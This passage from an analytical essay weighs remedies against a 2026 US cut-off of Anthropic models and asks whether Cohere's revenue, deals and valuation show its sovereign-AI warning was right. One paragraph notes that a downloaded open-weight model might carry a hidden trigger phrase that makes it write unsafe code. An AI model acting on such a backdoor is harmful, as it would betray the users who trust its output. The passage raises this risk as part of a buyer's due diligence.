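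Gomez warns governments against a "single point of failure", but he also told Nolan that democracies should "back champions and not spread our bets". A country that ran all its public services on one company's hosted models would have a single point of failure, even if the company were domestic. The two pieces of advice are compatible only if the champion's customers hold copies of its models that work without the company. A German ministry could already do this by downloading Command A+ and paying a German firm to run it on German machines. Neither an order from Ottawa to Cohere nor a change in Cohere's ownership would stop the model from running.

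## Other ways to guard against a cut-off

A ministry that downloads Command A+ is safe from a cut-off because it holds a copy, but it could just as well hold a copy of another developer's model. Even if Cohere protects its customers as well as Gomez says, that is a reason to buy from it only if nothing else protects them better or more cheaply, which is the fourth step in the argument for switching. There are serious alternatives. A buyer could use several suppliers or run an open-weight model from any country that publishes one. A government could also seek a promise of access from Washington or build a frontier model jointly with other countries.

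### Several suppliers and the ability to switch

Ren Ito, co-founder and chairman of the Japanese developer Sakana AI, argues in *AI sovereignty is about options, not ownership* (2026) that governments are solving the wrong problem if they respond to the ban by building a national model. He thinks AI moves too fast for national champions to succeed, because competitors match the leading model within months and even a country that spends tens of billions of dollars faces poor odds against the biggest technology firms. He would rather countries learn to test many models, choose among them and switch quickly when one becomes unavailable.

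Ito also thinks that being able to switch models deters coercion, because a foreign government gains little by withdrawing a model that a country can easily replace. That makes sense for a threat made during a trade dispute, but it applies less to an order like the one in June, which Lutnick doesn't seem to have aimed at allies. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, calls such cut-offs "mere collateral damage" of American domestic policy. A second supplier would have reduced a Japanese company's losses in June, but it wouldn't have stopped Lutnick from signing the letter.

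Like Frosst, Ito recommends a remedy that his company sells. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* describes a product that behaves like a single model but passes work to a pool of other models, and reroutes it if a supplier restricts access to one of them. A customer that reaches every model through Fugu depends on Sakana to keep Fugu running. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *Sovereign AI After Fugu* is positive about the approach but says it addresses only part of the problem and doesn't make export controls obsolete.

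Switching works only if another model can do the job. In June, a company that lost Fable 5 could use GPT-5.5 for most purposes, but a security team that lost Mythos 5 had no obvious equal, only partial substitutes. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the EU had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber while it was still negotiating for Mythos in early July.

Ito also wants each country to have its own experts, in AI safety institutes and cybersecurity agencies, who can judge which models are useful and what risks they carry. Britain has such an institute, but it temporarily lost early access to new American models in the autumn because the US government asked the developers to hold them back. A country can still test a model after its release, but its companies may already be using it by then.

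### Carney and the lesson of 2008

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, drew a similar lesson two days after the order. Gillies and Ma (2026), in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, report that he told reporters in Ireland, "It is never a good idea to have one option." He said nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong to accept the situation and not "build out and diversify". Hemmadi (2026), in *U.S. controls on Anthropic show need for AI alternatives, not reliance*, adds that Carney was talking about the tools countries use for security and critical systems, where he wanted "redundancy". Less critical tools, such as those a marketing department uses, may not all need a backup.

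Carney, who ran the Bank of Canada during the 2008 financial crisis and later the Bank of England, compared dependence on a few AI models with the links between banks before that crisis. "We have similar things in terms of model risk," he said, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. Many banks held similar assets and had lent to one another, so they got into trouble together even though they had believed they were spreading their risks.

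The comparison fits a company that has accounts with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and thinks it has diversified. It fits the suppliers less well, because a failing bank can bring down the banks that lent to it, whereas OpenAI's models kept working normally after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.

Carney's two verbs also describe different remedies. "Diversify" is Ito's advice, and a company can follow it by opening an account with a second provider. "Build out" is closer to what Cohere wants. Carney had begun doing that before the ban, when he launched a $2.3 billion national AI strategy on 4 June that included a supercomputer and other computing infrastructure under Canadian control. His government's later investment in Cohere suggests he sees no conflict between the two remedies.

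### Why more American suppliers soon stop helping

In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics expects the risk of a government cut-off to extend to future models from OpenAI and Google. The US government's request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6, ten days later, suggests he was right.

Some arithmetic shows how much a second or third American supplier is worth. Let *s* be the chance that a supplier has an interruption of its own in a given year, and *c* the chance of an order that covers every American developer. With *n* American suppliers, the chance of losing all of them at some point in the year is roughly

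*c* + (1 − *c*) × *s*ⁿ.

Suppose, for illustration, that *s* is 10% and *c* is 2%. The chance is 11.8% with one supplier, about 3% with two and 2.1% with three. Signing up with more American developers can't bring it below 2%. If the third supplier is outside the United States and its interruptions are independent of the others', the chance falls to about 0.3%.

A second American supplier therefore provides most of the protection against ordinary trouble, and it is easy to arrange. After that, adding a non-American supplier matters more than adding another American one. The non-American supplier doesn't have to come from the customer's own country. A bank in Toronto could choose Mistral, and a bank in Paris could choose Cohere.

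### A promise of access from Washington

European leaders tried to negotiate while the ban was still in force. At the G7 summit in Évian, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, led talks on deploying the most advanced models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Diplomats told Reuters that several delegations had discussed wider access with Lutnick around a dinner on 15 June, and one diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies (Arab News, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). Lutnick lifted the controls two weeks later, apparently without promising the allies anything.

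Such a promise would most help organisations that need the strongest model available, such as the agencies that protect power grids and hospitals from hackers. An agreement could give them Mythos itself, rather than the substitute they would get from using several suppliers or an open-weight model. It would help an ordinary company less, because the company can't negotiate with the US government and would depend on its own government's deal to cover it.

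It is hard to make Washington keep its word. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) proposes that Europe host data centres for American developers, who would then lose a great deal if their government cut Europe off. These companies need the capacity. By May, Anthropic had agreed to pay xAI, a direct competitor, $1.25 billion a month for computing power. Leicht also prefers deals of this kind to building a rival model, but he doubts that economic interest restrains the current administration. The June order gives his doubt some support, since Lutnick issued it even though it hurt an American company and its American customers.

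Since then, the allies have obtained access, but it comes late and Washington can withdraw it. Axios noted in July that the Commerce Department could still pull the models back when it saw fit. In August, the White House's testing framework provided for trusted partners to see advanced models early, but Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify (*Scoop*, 2026). Many American companies wanted to join the partner programme, but nobody outside the administration seemed to understand it, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

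Months of friendly negotiation got the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, a very good model, but one version behind what American organisations could use. By September, ENISA was testing Mythos 5 alongside OpenAI's newest system (The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*). The access came after a three-month delay and did not include the newer Mythos 5.1 (Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*). At the time, Anthropic was offering that version only to American organisations, though it said it was working with the government to widen access. A senior US official told Politico that Washington wanted to review new models first "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

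Washington may also want something in return. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, examines a US scheme to sell allies complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications. At least 51% of the hardware's value must be American, and the packages may not include Chinese open-weight models. GPPi worries that the US government could require buyers to take the rest of the package to get access to restricted technology. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a draft State Department letter, seen by Reuters in August, telling countries they could not belong to both a US-led supply-chain pact and "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Reuters could not determine whether the department would send it. If that became policy, a country might have to give up some of its other protections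 in exchange for a promise that no court would enforce.

### Open-weight models from any country

An organisation with its own servers can download an open-weight model and keep it in case it loses access to a hosted one. Brookings recommends this as a fallback for countries that would otherwise lose their AI when someone restricts a proprietary system. It protects against the same events as a copy of Command A+ would, because in both cases the organisation has the weights and the machines to run them.

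The best of these models are Chinese. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says they reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does and are beyond the reach of American export controls. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, was more cautious in June, estimating that Chinese models trailed American ones by 20 to 30 percent in basic capability (The Next Web, 2026). On Artificial Analysis's autumn tests, the best open-weight model trailed the best American one by more than that, but it was still far ahead of Cohere's Command A+. A buyer who only wants a capable reserve, and doesn't mind where it comes from, therefore has better choices than Cohere's model.

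Many buyers do mind that a model is Chinese, but some of their worries apply to the Chinese company's website rather than to the model's weights. If a law firm types a client's secrets into a chatbot that runs in China, the Chinese authorities may be able to obtain them. But if the firm downloads the same model and runs it on a machine with no outside connection, the model cannot send anything to anyone.

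Even a model running on an isolated machine may have been trained to give slanted answers on political subjects, or to write subtly unsafe code when a particular phrase appears. A buyer can't rule this out by inspecting the weights. Testing helps, but nobody can test every possible request. The risk is small if the model summarises invoices and a person reads the result, and much larger if it controls equipment in a power station. Brookings expects regulators, security services and insurers to reject Chinese control of critical systems whatever the price. A customer worried about this can use open weights from France, Canada or the United States, but there are fewer to choose from.

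A buyer also needs to check each model's licence, because even Cohere's downloadable models don't all allow commercial use. The buyer should save a copy of the licence with the weights, since the developer may release the next version on stricter terms.

Governments may add restrictions of their own. GPPi mentions a recent debate in Washington about limiting American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. If such limits took effect, the Toronto office of an American bank could have to delete a Chinese model it kept in reserve, and would lose its protection against a cut-off.

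Chinese developers may also stop publishing their models. Zhou called AI that finds software vulnerabilities a national strategic asset. American officials think about Mythos in much the same way, and they restricted it. If Beijing agrees with Zhou, the best Chinese security models may stay in China. Customers would still have the models they had already downloaded, which would be an adequate reserve for a few months but a poor one after a few years.

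### A frontier model built by several countries

Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so it makes sense for countries to share the cost. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, responded to the ban by proposing that the EU pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain, Nolan reports. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) had gone further the previous October, calling for an "Airbus for AI", after the aircraft maker that European governments created to compete with Boeing. The AI venture would train open-source base models for others to build on.

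The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that such a project is feasible. It cites more than €20 billion of planned European computing capacity and notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. It also points to DeepSeek and Mistral as evidence that clever design can produce near-frontier models for much less money.

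Leicht puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years. He admits that his figures are rough, but he sets them out in enough detail for others to argue with:

| Item | Leicht's estimate, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Chips and secure data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments and subsidies to keep voters and regions on board | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying parts of existing developers | 25 |
| Computing power until the new data centres open | 25 |
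| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | 3 |

These items total between $486 billion and $511 billion. The project would need about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips and 5 to 6 gigawatts of electricity, roughly the output of five or six large nuclear reactors. Leicht thinks it might produce a frontier model within two years of its launch. He also expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, according to a summary of an interview with him by Tom Reed. At that rate, waiting from June to December 2026 would raise the price to about $600 billion.

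The two estimates differ so much partly because they count different things. Leicht says the low figures quoted for Chinese models cover only the final training run, leaving out earlier experiments, later training and the AI agents that now do much of a developer's own research. His average of $125 billion a year seems plausible, since AI Frontiers puts Meta's capital investment in 2026 at the same amount, and Meta's models still didn't match those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

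Nobody has committed money on anything like that scale. On 30 July the European Commission invited bids for up to seven large computing centres, with up to €10 billion of public money and a target of at least €20 billion from private investors. Brookings, which reports these figures, doesn't expect the first centre to operate before about mid-2028. It recommends a more modest joint effort, mainly on AI for factories, transport and hospitals, but says even this would need several hundred billion dollars, and existing funds can supply only tens of billions.

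Washington could also stop the project by refusing to sell it chips, since almost all the suitable ones come from Nvidia. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the coalition would respond by withholding the Dutch machines and other supplies that chipmakers need. Brookings thinks that using these supplies as a threat would invite the confrontation the countries want to avoid, and prefers stockpiles and a wider choice of suppliers. The threat might work if every member stood firm, but Leicht expects the United States to offer individual members good reasons to leave.

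Even if the model were built, a coalition that hosted it could switch it off, so a hospital in Winnipeg would depend on several governments instead of one. Publishing the weights, as the commentary in the Taipei Times proposed, would solve that problem. But if the model were as good at hacking as Mythos, criminals could use it too, and the members' security services might object for the same reasons Lutnick gave.

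Leicht doesn't expect any of this to happen. He wrote the plan partly to show what full independence would cost. A government that finds the cost absurd learns something about its other options.

### How the remedies compare

The table shows how each remedy would work in four events, ordered from mildest to most severe. In the second, Washington bars one American developer from serving any foreigners. In the last, the United States stops selling AI chips abroad but does not restrict hosted services.

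| Remedy | One model withdrawn | One American developer cut off | All US models cut off | Chip supplies stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several American suppliers | Work moves to another model | Work moves to another supplier | No protection | Services on American soil continue |
| Several suppliers, one of them outside the US | Work moves to another model | Work moves to another supplier | The foreign supplier remains, if it has room for new customers | American services continue; the foreign supplier can't easily grow |
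| Access agreement with Washington | Helps if the order exempts partners; no help if everyone loses the model | The same | Helps if Washington keeps its word | Helps only if it covers chips |
| Open-weight model on the customer's machines | Keeps running, usually with weaker results | Keeps running | Keeps running | Keeps running until chips fail or demand grows |
| Joint frontier model | Would protect, but doesn't exist | Would protect, but doesn't exist | Would protect, but doesn't exist | The finished model would run; the next one might not get trained |
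| National supplier, hosted | Keeps running | Keeps running | Keeps running, unless it uses an American cloud | Keeps running, perhaps with too little capacity |
| National supplier, copy on the customer's machines | Keeps running, usually with weaker results | Keeps running | Keeps running | Keeps running until chips fail or demand grows |

Only the first event has happened. Any organisation with a second supplier could cope with it, and most Anthropic customers didn't need one, because Opus 4.8 stayed available. The second event would be more disruptive, but a second American supplier would still be enough. A national supplier adds protection only from the third event onwards, and an open-weight model adds the same protection.

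The last two events might also happen together. A US government hostile enough to cut an ally off from every American model would probably also stop selling it the chips to build replacements. A foreign hosted service could then quickly run out of capacity as new customers rushed to it. Organisations that already had a model on their own machines would be much better off, whoever had made it.

### What Cohere can say in reply

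Cohere doesn't have to claim that its customers should use only its models. A.J. Bhadelia, its head of global government affairs, told Axios that governments were deciding to work with American technology where possible and that "we'll build around what we can't". Gomez likewise wants nations to "rely on diverse providers". On this view, a government could sign an access agreement for its cyber defenders, let most of its departments use Claude or GPT, and keep Cohere's models for work that must never stop. This plan is sensible and compatible with Ito's advice.

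Cohere could then use Ito's argument to support its own case, because switching requires other models to switch to. If every country took his advice and nobody outside the United States and China trained models, an order covering all American developers would leave only Chinese models and whatever old weights people had saved. Ito's company, Sakana, seems to accept this, since it plans to add its own models to Fugu. His deterrence argument also depends on independent developers, because a threat to leave American suppliers means little without good alternatives.

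Leicht objects that companies that stay some months behind the leaders, which he calls "fast-followers", solve the wrong problem. If Washington cuts off access to the best models and those models turn out to be decisive, a follower is too far behind to help. If Washington doesn't cut off access, countries would do better to import the best models.

But the June ban was neither of these. Washington withdrew two models for less than three weeks, and many of the tasks people used them for didn't require the best model. A competent follower is useful in that situation, and Leicht himself accepts that followers reduce American leverage a little and provide secure access for tasks that don't need a frontier model.

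There is a good case for someone outside the United States to keep building models, but it doesn't have to be Cohere. Mistral also builds them, and Brookings reports that South Korean developers produced four notable models in the first half of 2026. Cohere also has to offer an alternative that people would want to switch to, and its best general model currently trails other open-weight models by a wide margin. Cohere is more attractive to buyers who rule out Chinese software, since they have far fewer models to choose from.

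The reply is also more persuasive to governments than to companies. Every Canadian firm benefits a little if a Canadian developer exists, even if the firm buys nothing from it. A bank can use Claude on ordinary days and keep Command A+ as a reserve without paying Cohere. If every bank did that, Cohere might not survive to release the next version. Economists call this a free-rider problem, and the usual solution is public funding. Brookings suggests that governments provide it by promising a share of their contracts to suppliers from participating countries. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, so even a small share would be worth far more than most research grants.

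Cohere might be able to join the American export scheme. According to GPPi, the Commerce Department can let a foreign "national champion", such as Mistral in France, supply the model in an otherwise American package, but only in its home country. If Cohere did the same in Canada, its customers would get a Canadian model on mostly American hardware, so they would still be wise to keep a copy of the model elsewhere.

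## Whether the rise in demand shows that Cohere was right

Since the ban, Cohere has reported a rush of enquiries, announced new partners and raised a large sum from investors, including the Canadian government. This may not show that Frosst's warning was right, because some of these deals were under way before June and Anthropic has also prospered since the ban.

### The enquiries

On 15 June, Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, told Bloomberg that the company had received a "huge number of inbounds", or inquiries from potential customers. *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models* (Riehl, 2026) reports that she said businesses wanted to diversify both their models and the software that manages them. Governments outside the United States and China worried about whether they could get the technology at all, and even investors came for advice. Augure,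 another Toronto AI company, also reported a large increase in emails and requests after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.

These reports are plausible, but neither company gave a number. "Huge" could mean that Cohere's enquiries rose from five to 50, or from 1,000 to 1,100. Neither named a customer that had signed a contract because of the ban, and there had hardly been time. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic late on Friday afternoon, so Pineau was describing a weekend and part of a Monday.

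An enquiry also commits the sender to nothing, and worried buyers had few companies to contact. Fortune counts Cohere and Mistral among the few prominent developers of large models outside the United States and China. Cohere would probably have received many enquiries whether or not it had the best remedy. A business that wants to diversify may well keep its American supplier, which fits the weaker conclusion that nobody should depend wholly on one country.

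### Revenue before and after June

Contracts are better evidence than emails. The usual measure for a company like Cohere is annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions and contracts. Cohere rarely publishes this figure, so the table uses leaks and also estimates by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. All figures are in US dollars.

| Date | Recurring revenue | Source |
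|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $62 million | Sacra |
| May 2025 | $100 million | Reuters' *AI firm Cohere doubles annualized revenue to $100 million on enterprise focus* (2025) |
| October 2025 | $150 million | Sacra's *Cohere at $150M ARR* |
| End of 2025 | $240 million | BetaKit's *Cohere reportedly soars past revenue target, with $240-million USD ARR* |
| End of September 2026 | About $400 million | Calculated from Cohere's reported growth |

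The last figure follows from Cohere's statement, reported in *'Frontier fatalism'* (Dina, 2026), that its recurring revenue grew by more than 165% in the year to the end of September. If recurring revenue was about $150 million at the start of that year, it was about $400 million at the end.

That is fast growth, but slower than before. Cohere grew by an average of about 40% a quarter in 2025, from $62 million to $240 million, and by about 18% a quarter in the first nine months of 2026, from $240 million to $400 million. If it had kept up its 2025 pace, it would have reached about $660 million by the end of September. Growth rates usually fall as a company gets bigger, and Cohere might have slowed down more without the ban. Still, these figures show no surge after June.

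September may have been too early to see an effect on revenue. A bank or a ministry can take many months to test a system, negotiate terms and get approval, so an enquiry from June might not become revenue until 2027. A revenue figure for the end of June would at least separate the quarter before the ban from the quarter after it.

Cohere also says that it had 300 customers by October, 20 times as many as a year earlier. That implies about 15 customers in the autumn of 2025, paying an average of $10 million a year each, compared with about $1.3 million a year later. Perhaps most of the new customers are small or have only just started paying, or perhaps Cohere changed how it counts them. The increase took place over a whole year, and the ban came more than halfway through it.

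Cohere's own explanations give the ban little prominence. Francois Chadwick, its finance chief, attributed the rise in demand to security and efficiency, as customers face rising computing costs and AI-driven hacking, according to the Chinese-language 财联社's *英伟达站台参投，加拿大AI新贵估值突破200亿美元* (2026). Sacra attributes the growth to the launch of North, Cohere's workplace assistant, which brought in new customers and led existing ones to buy more. Cohere's press release does refer to "surging global demand" for sovereign AI (Cohere, 2026), but the company was raising money and had an incentive to describe demand that way.

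### Deals that were already under way

Several of the deals that people might credit to the ban began before it.

| Deal | Before 12 June | After 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Merger with Aleph Alpha | The companies agreed to combine in April | They signed the final agreement in September |
| Financing round | Schwarz Group promised US$600 million in April and agreed to lead | Cohere completed the first part in October |
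| Ottawa's stake | A minister promised in 2025 to "build Cohere"; the national AI strategy came out on 4 June | Carney announced the investment on 29 October |
| Canadian infrastructure with Bell | Bell was already a partner | Four companies announced a joint project on 19 June |
| Alliance with PwC | No public announcement | Announced on 5 October |

Four companies are unlikely to have negotiated an infrastructure project in a week, so the ban probably influenced little more than the timing of the Bell announcement. The deal that the ban most likely helped bring about is the one with PwC, the accounting and consulting firm. Cohere will supply the models and software, and PwC will provide the consulting, starting in Canada. But Stan found that the two companies had disclosed no client, contract value or timetable. PwC is also on Cohere's list of customers, so it is presumably paying Cohere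 for something, but the amount is unclear.

Demand for sovereign AI in general was also high before June. In the spring, Asplund estimated in *$100B sovereign AI boom* that governments had committed more than $100 billion to it. He cited the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic and Donald Trump's treatment of American allies as causes. Mistral reported that its business tripled in the first 100 days of Trump's second term, more than a year before the ban.

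This earlier demand partly supports Frosst because it shows that others had noticed the same danger, though they didn't necessarily agree on the remedy. Asplund counts American cloud companies among the biggest beneficiaries, since Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle all sell "sovereign" versions of their services to foreign governments.

### The financing round

On 29 October, Cohere announced the first close of its Series E financing round. It hopes to raise up to C$7 billion (about US$5 billion), which it calls the largest private financing in Canadian technology history. Cohere declined to say how much investors had committed, though Chadwick told Bloomberg that the first close included "most of it".

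Reports of Cohere's value differ because some are in Canadian dollars and include the new money. Bloomberg's figure of US$20.5 billion excludes the new money. Adding that US$5 billion gives US$25.5 billion, which is roughly the C$35.7 billion that Cohere announced.

Cohere's valuation roughly tripled from US$7 billion in September 2025 in about a year, but most of the increase came before the ban in June. In April, the merger with Aleph Alpha valued the combined company at about US$20 billion, and Cohere's shareholders were to own roughly 90% of it, a stake worth about US$18 billion. If the October valuation also covers both companies, it was only about 2.5% higher than in April. If it covers Cohere alone, it was about 14% higher than the value of that stake.

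The ban may have helped Cohere raise more money, even if the price per share hardly moved. *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (McLauchlan, 2026) cites a September report in the Globe and Mail that Cohere was in talks to raise US$2 billion to US$3 billion. A month later the target was US$5 billion. But US$600 million of that came from Schwarz Group, a German retailer and major shareholder in Aleph Alpha, which had promised it in April, before the ban, as part of the merger deal (Fortune, 2026). Two other investors, Nvidia and Bell, also have commercial reasons to want Cohere to grow, because Nvidia sells chips to Cohere and Bell sells Cohere's models.

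Investors can also back Cohere without answering the question BetaKit asked, because a fund can make money on the company if customers are afraid of Washington, even if their fear is exaggerated.

### Ottawa's $1.6 billion

The government's investment is in Canadian dollars and is worth at most about US$1.14 billion. Ottawa will pay it in stages while Cohere reports on its progress. Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) lists what Cohere promised in return. Cohere must keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters. By 2030, it must create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada and commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure there. It also agreed to invest in research partnerships and keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

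These are mostly the aims of industrial policy, a government's effort to build up industry at home. They would make sense even if no foreign government ever cut off access to a model. None of the published promises gives customers a copy of a model they could keep running during a cut-off.

Ottawa's interest in Cohere also predates the ban. Mélanie Joly, the industry minister, said in 2025, "We will build Cohere, and we will make it a Canadian champion." Scott (2026), in *Why Canada’s Cohere stake has struck a nerve*, adds that the government confirmed in its AI strategy that it intended to take stakes in promising AI companies. Carney launched that strategy eight days before Lutnick's letter.

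The ban probably did have some influence on the size of the investment in Cohere, which is three times as large as the Canadian Tech Growth Fund, a fund with a similar purpose. The government's own cyber defence agency had lost access to Mythos in June, and Carney had said publicly that Canada needed more than one option. In October he called the investment one "in choice, in security", which sounds like the same concern. But he announced it at a summit with the European Union, where he was trying to reduce Canada's dependence on the United States in general.

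The opposition doubts that Cohere needed the money. Adam Chambers, a Conservative member of parliament, asked what gap the government was filling when Canada has large pension funds and plenty of technology investors. His colleague Leslyn Lewis asked how much of the company Canadians would own and what would happen if someone bought it. McIntyre (2026), in *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment*, reports that the state corporation that negotiated the deal declined to disclose its terms. If Ottawa pays the full amount for ordinary shares at the announced valuation, it will own about 4.5%. A shareholder that small can't normally block a sale by voting, so the promise to stay Canadian depends on contract terms the public can't read.

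### Anthropic after the ban

If rising demand proves a company right, the case is stronger for Anthropic than for Cohere. Investors valued Anthropic at US$183 billion in September 2025. In July 2026, a month after the ban, Nichols gave its latest valuation as US$965 billion. In November it went public in the largest flotation in history. *Anthropic tested the market. Will Cohere follow?* (Rieger, 2026) put its value after the first day of trading at nearly US$1.3 trillion, while the Associated Press put it at about US$1.75 trillion. Even on the lower figure, Anthropic's value had risen about sevenfold in 14 months, while Cohere's had roughly tripled in 13.

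Investors evidently didn't think the ban had ruined Anthropic's business. But a company's stock-market value reflects what investors expect from all its customers, so it is weak evidence about the foreign ones. American demand could have more than made up for losses in Toronto or Berlin. Anthropic might also have grown faster without the ban. Measuring the effect would require its sales figures outside the United States from before June and after July.

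A warning about export controls in Anthropic's share prospectus would not settle whether Cohere was right either. American companies that go public have to describe the risks to investors, and their lawyers tend to include anything that might later lead to a lawsuit. Such a warning would show that Anthropic takes the possibility seriously, but not that customers have left.

Some evidence suggests that foreign public bodies wanted more of Anthropic's technology after the ban. The EU's cybersecurity agency spent the summer trying to get Mythos 5 and was testing it by September. Governments can seek Anthropic's models and still look for a Canadian or French supplier, and many may be doing both.

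Gomez welcomed Anthropic's IPO, writing that "a rising tide lifts all boats," though he also hoped Anthropic would do more to support a healthy community of competitors. If he is right that the general boom in AI helps every company in the field, some of Cohere's growth would have happened without the ban.

### What a purchase reveals

The best reply on Cohere's behalf is that its customers are well placed to judge the risk of losing access to a model. They include two of Canada's largest banks, RBC and TD, and the German naval shipbuilder TKMS. Banks employ people to estimate risks, and they know better than any outside commentator what an interruption would cost them. Such a company's spending is better evidence of the risk than a politician's alarm or a supplier's press release.

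The difficulty is in knowing what the customer paid for. The earlier arithmetic compared the expected saving from fewer cut-offs, (*p* − *q*) × *L*, with the yearly advantage of the American model, *A*. But Cohere also offers things that have nothing to do with cut-offs, such as keeping confidential data inside the building. If *B* is their yearly value to the customer, it should buy when

(*p* − *q*) × *L* + *B* > *A*.

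Suppose again that the American model is worth an extra $100,000 a year. A bank that values confidentiality at $120,000 a year should choose Cohere even if it is certain that Washington will never cut anyone off, so its purchase doesn't show how it judges that risk.

Many of Cohere's customers may be like this bank. Reuters attributed Cohere's growth in early 2025 to its decision to focus on private installations for finance, healthcare and government, where data is sensitive. Sacra estimates that these installations now bring in about 85% of revenue. It also estimates that American customers still supplied about 55% of revenue in October 2025, after their share fell from about 85% in less than a year. Export controls on foreigners give American companies little reason to buy a Canadian model, but such companies may have excellent reasons to keep their data private.

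A change in buying after the ban would be more informative, because the ban didn't make confidentiality any more valuable. A second bank that values confidentiality at only $60,000 should switch if it thinks doing so lowers the yearly chance of a cut-off by more than four percentage points. If it estimated the reduction at one point in May and five in July, it would have switched to Cohere because of the ban. A sudden rise in sales to foreign customers like this one would show that informed buyers had raised their estimate of the risk. So far the public figures aren't detailed enough to show such a rise.

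Even these buyers could be overreacting. People often buy flood insurance after a flood and let it lapse a few dry years later, although the risk of flooding hasn't changed. A manager who has just read about the ban may likewise overestimate the chance of another, and a purchase is easier to defend when everyone else is making it. Cohere has also encouraged the worry. On 18 June, six days after the order, AFP's *Europe risks 'total irrelevance' without sovereign tech* (2026) reported Gomez's warning to Europe. He may be sincere, but any customers his warnings bring in aren't independent evidence that he is right.

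That problem doesn't apply to buyers who signed before June. Fujitsu in Japan and LG in South Korea were working with Cohere by October 2025, eight months before Lutnick's letter. If they were thinking about foreign control at the time, they deserve some credit for foresight, and so does Frosst. But their contracts can't also count as a response to the ban.

Sales figures can also understate how many people agree with Cohere. A hospital that downloads Command A+ as a backup pays nothing, so it doesn't appear in recurring revenue, even though it follows Frosst's advice more closely than a company that rents a model hosted by Cohere.

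Renewals would be a better test than first purchases. If customers who came to Cohere in the summer of 2026 renew in 2028, after two years without another ban, fear of a recent event will be a poor explanation for their decision. Cohere going public would also help, because it would have to publish audited accounts, which might show where its customers are. Gomez said in 2025 that Cohere could go public "soon", but in November 2026 he told the Wall Street Journal that the timing was uncertain.
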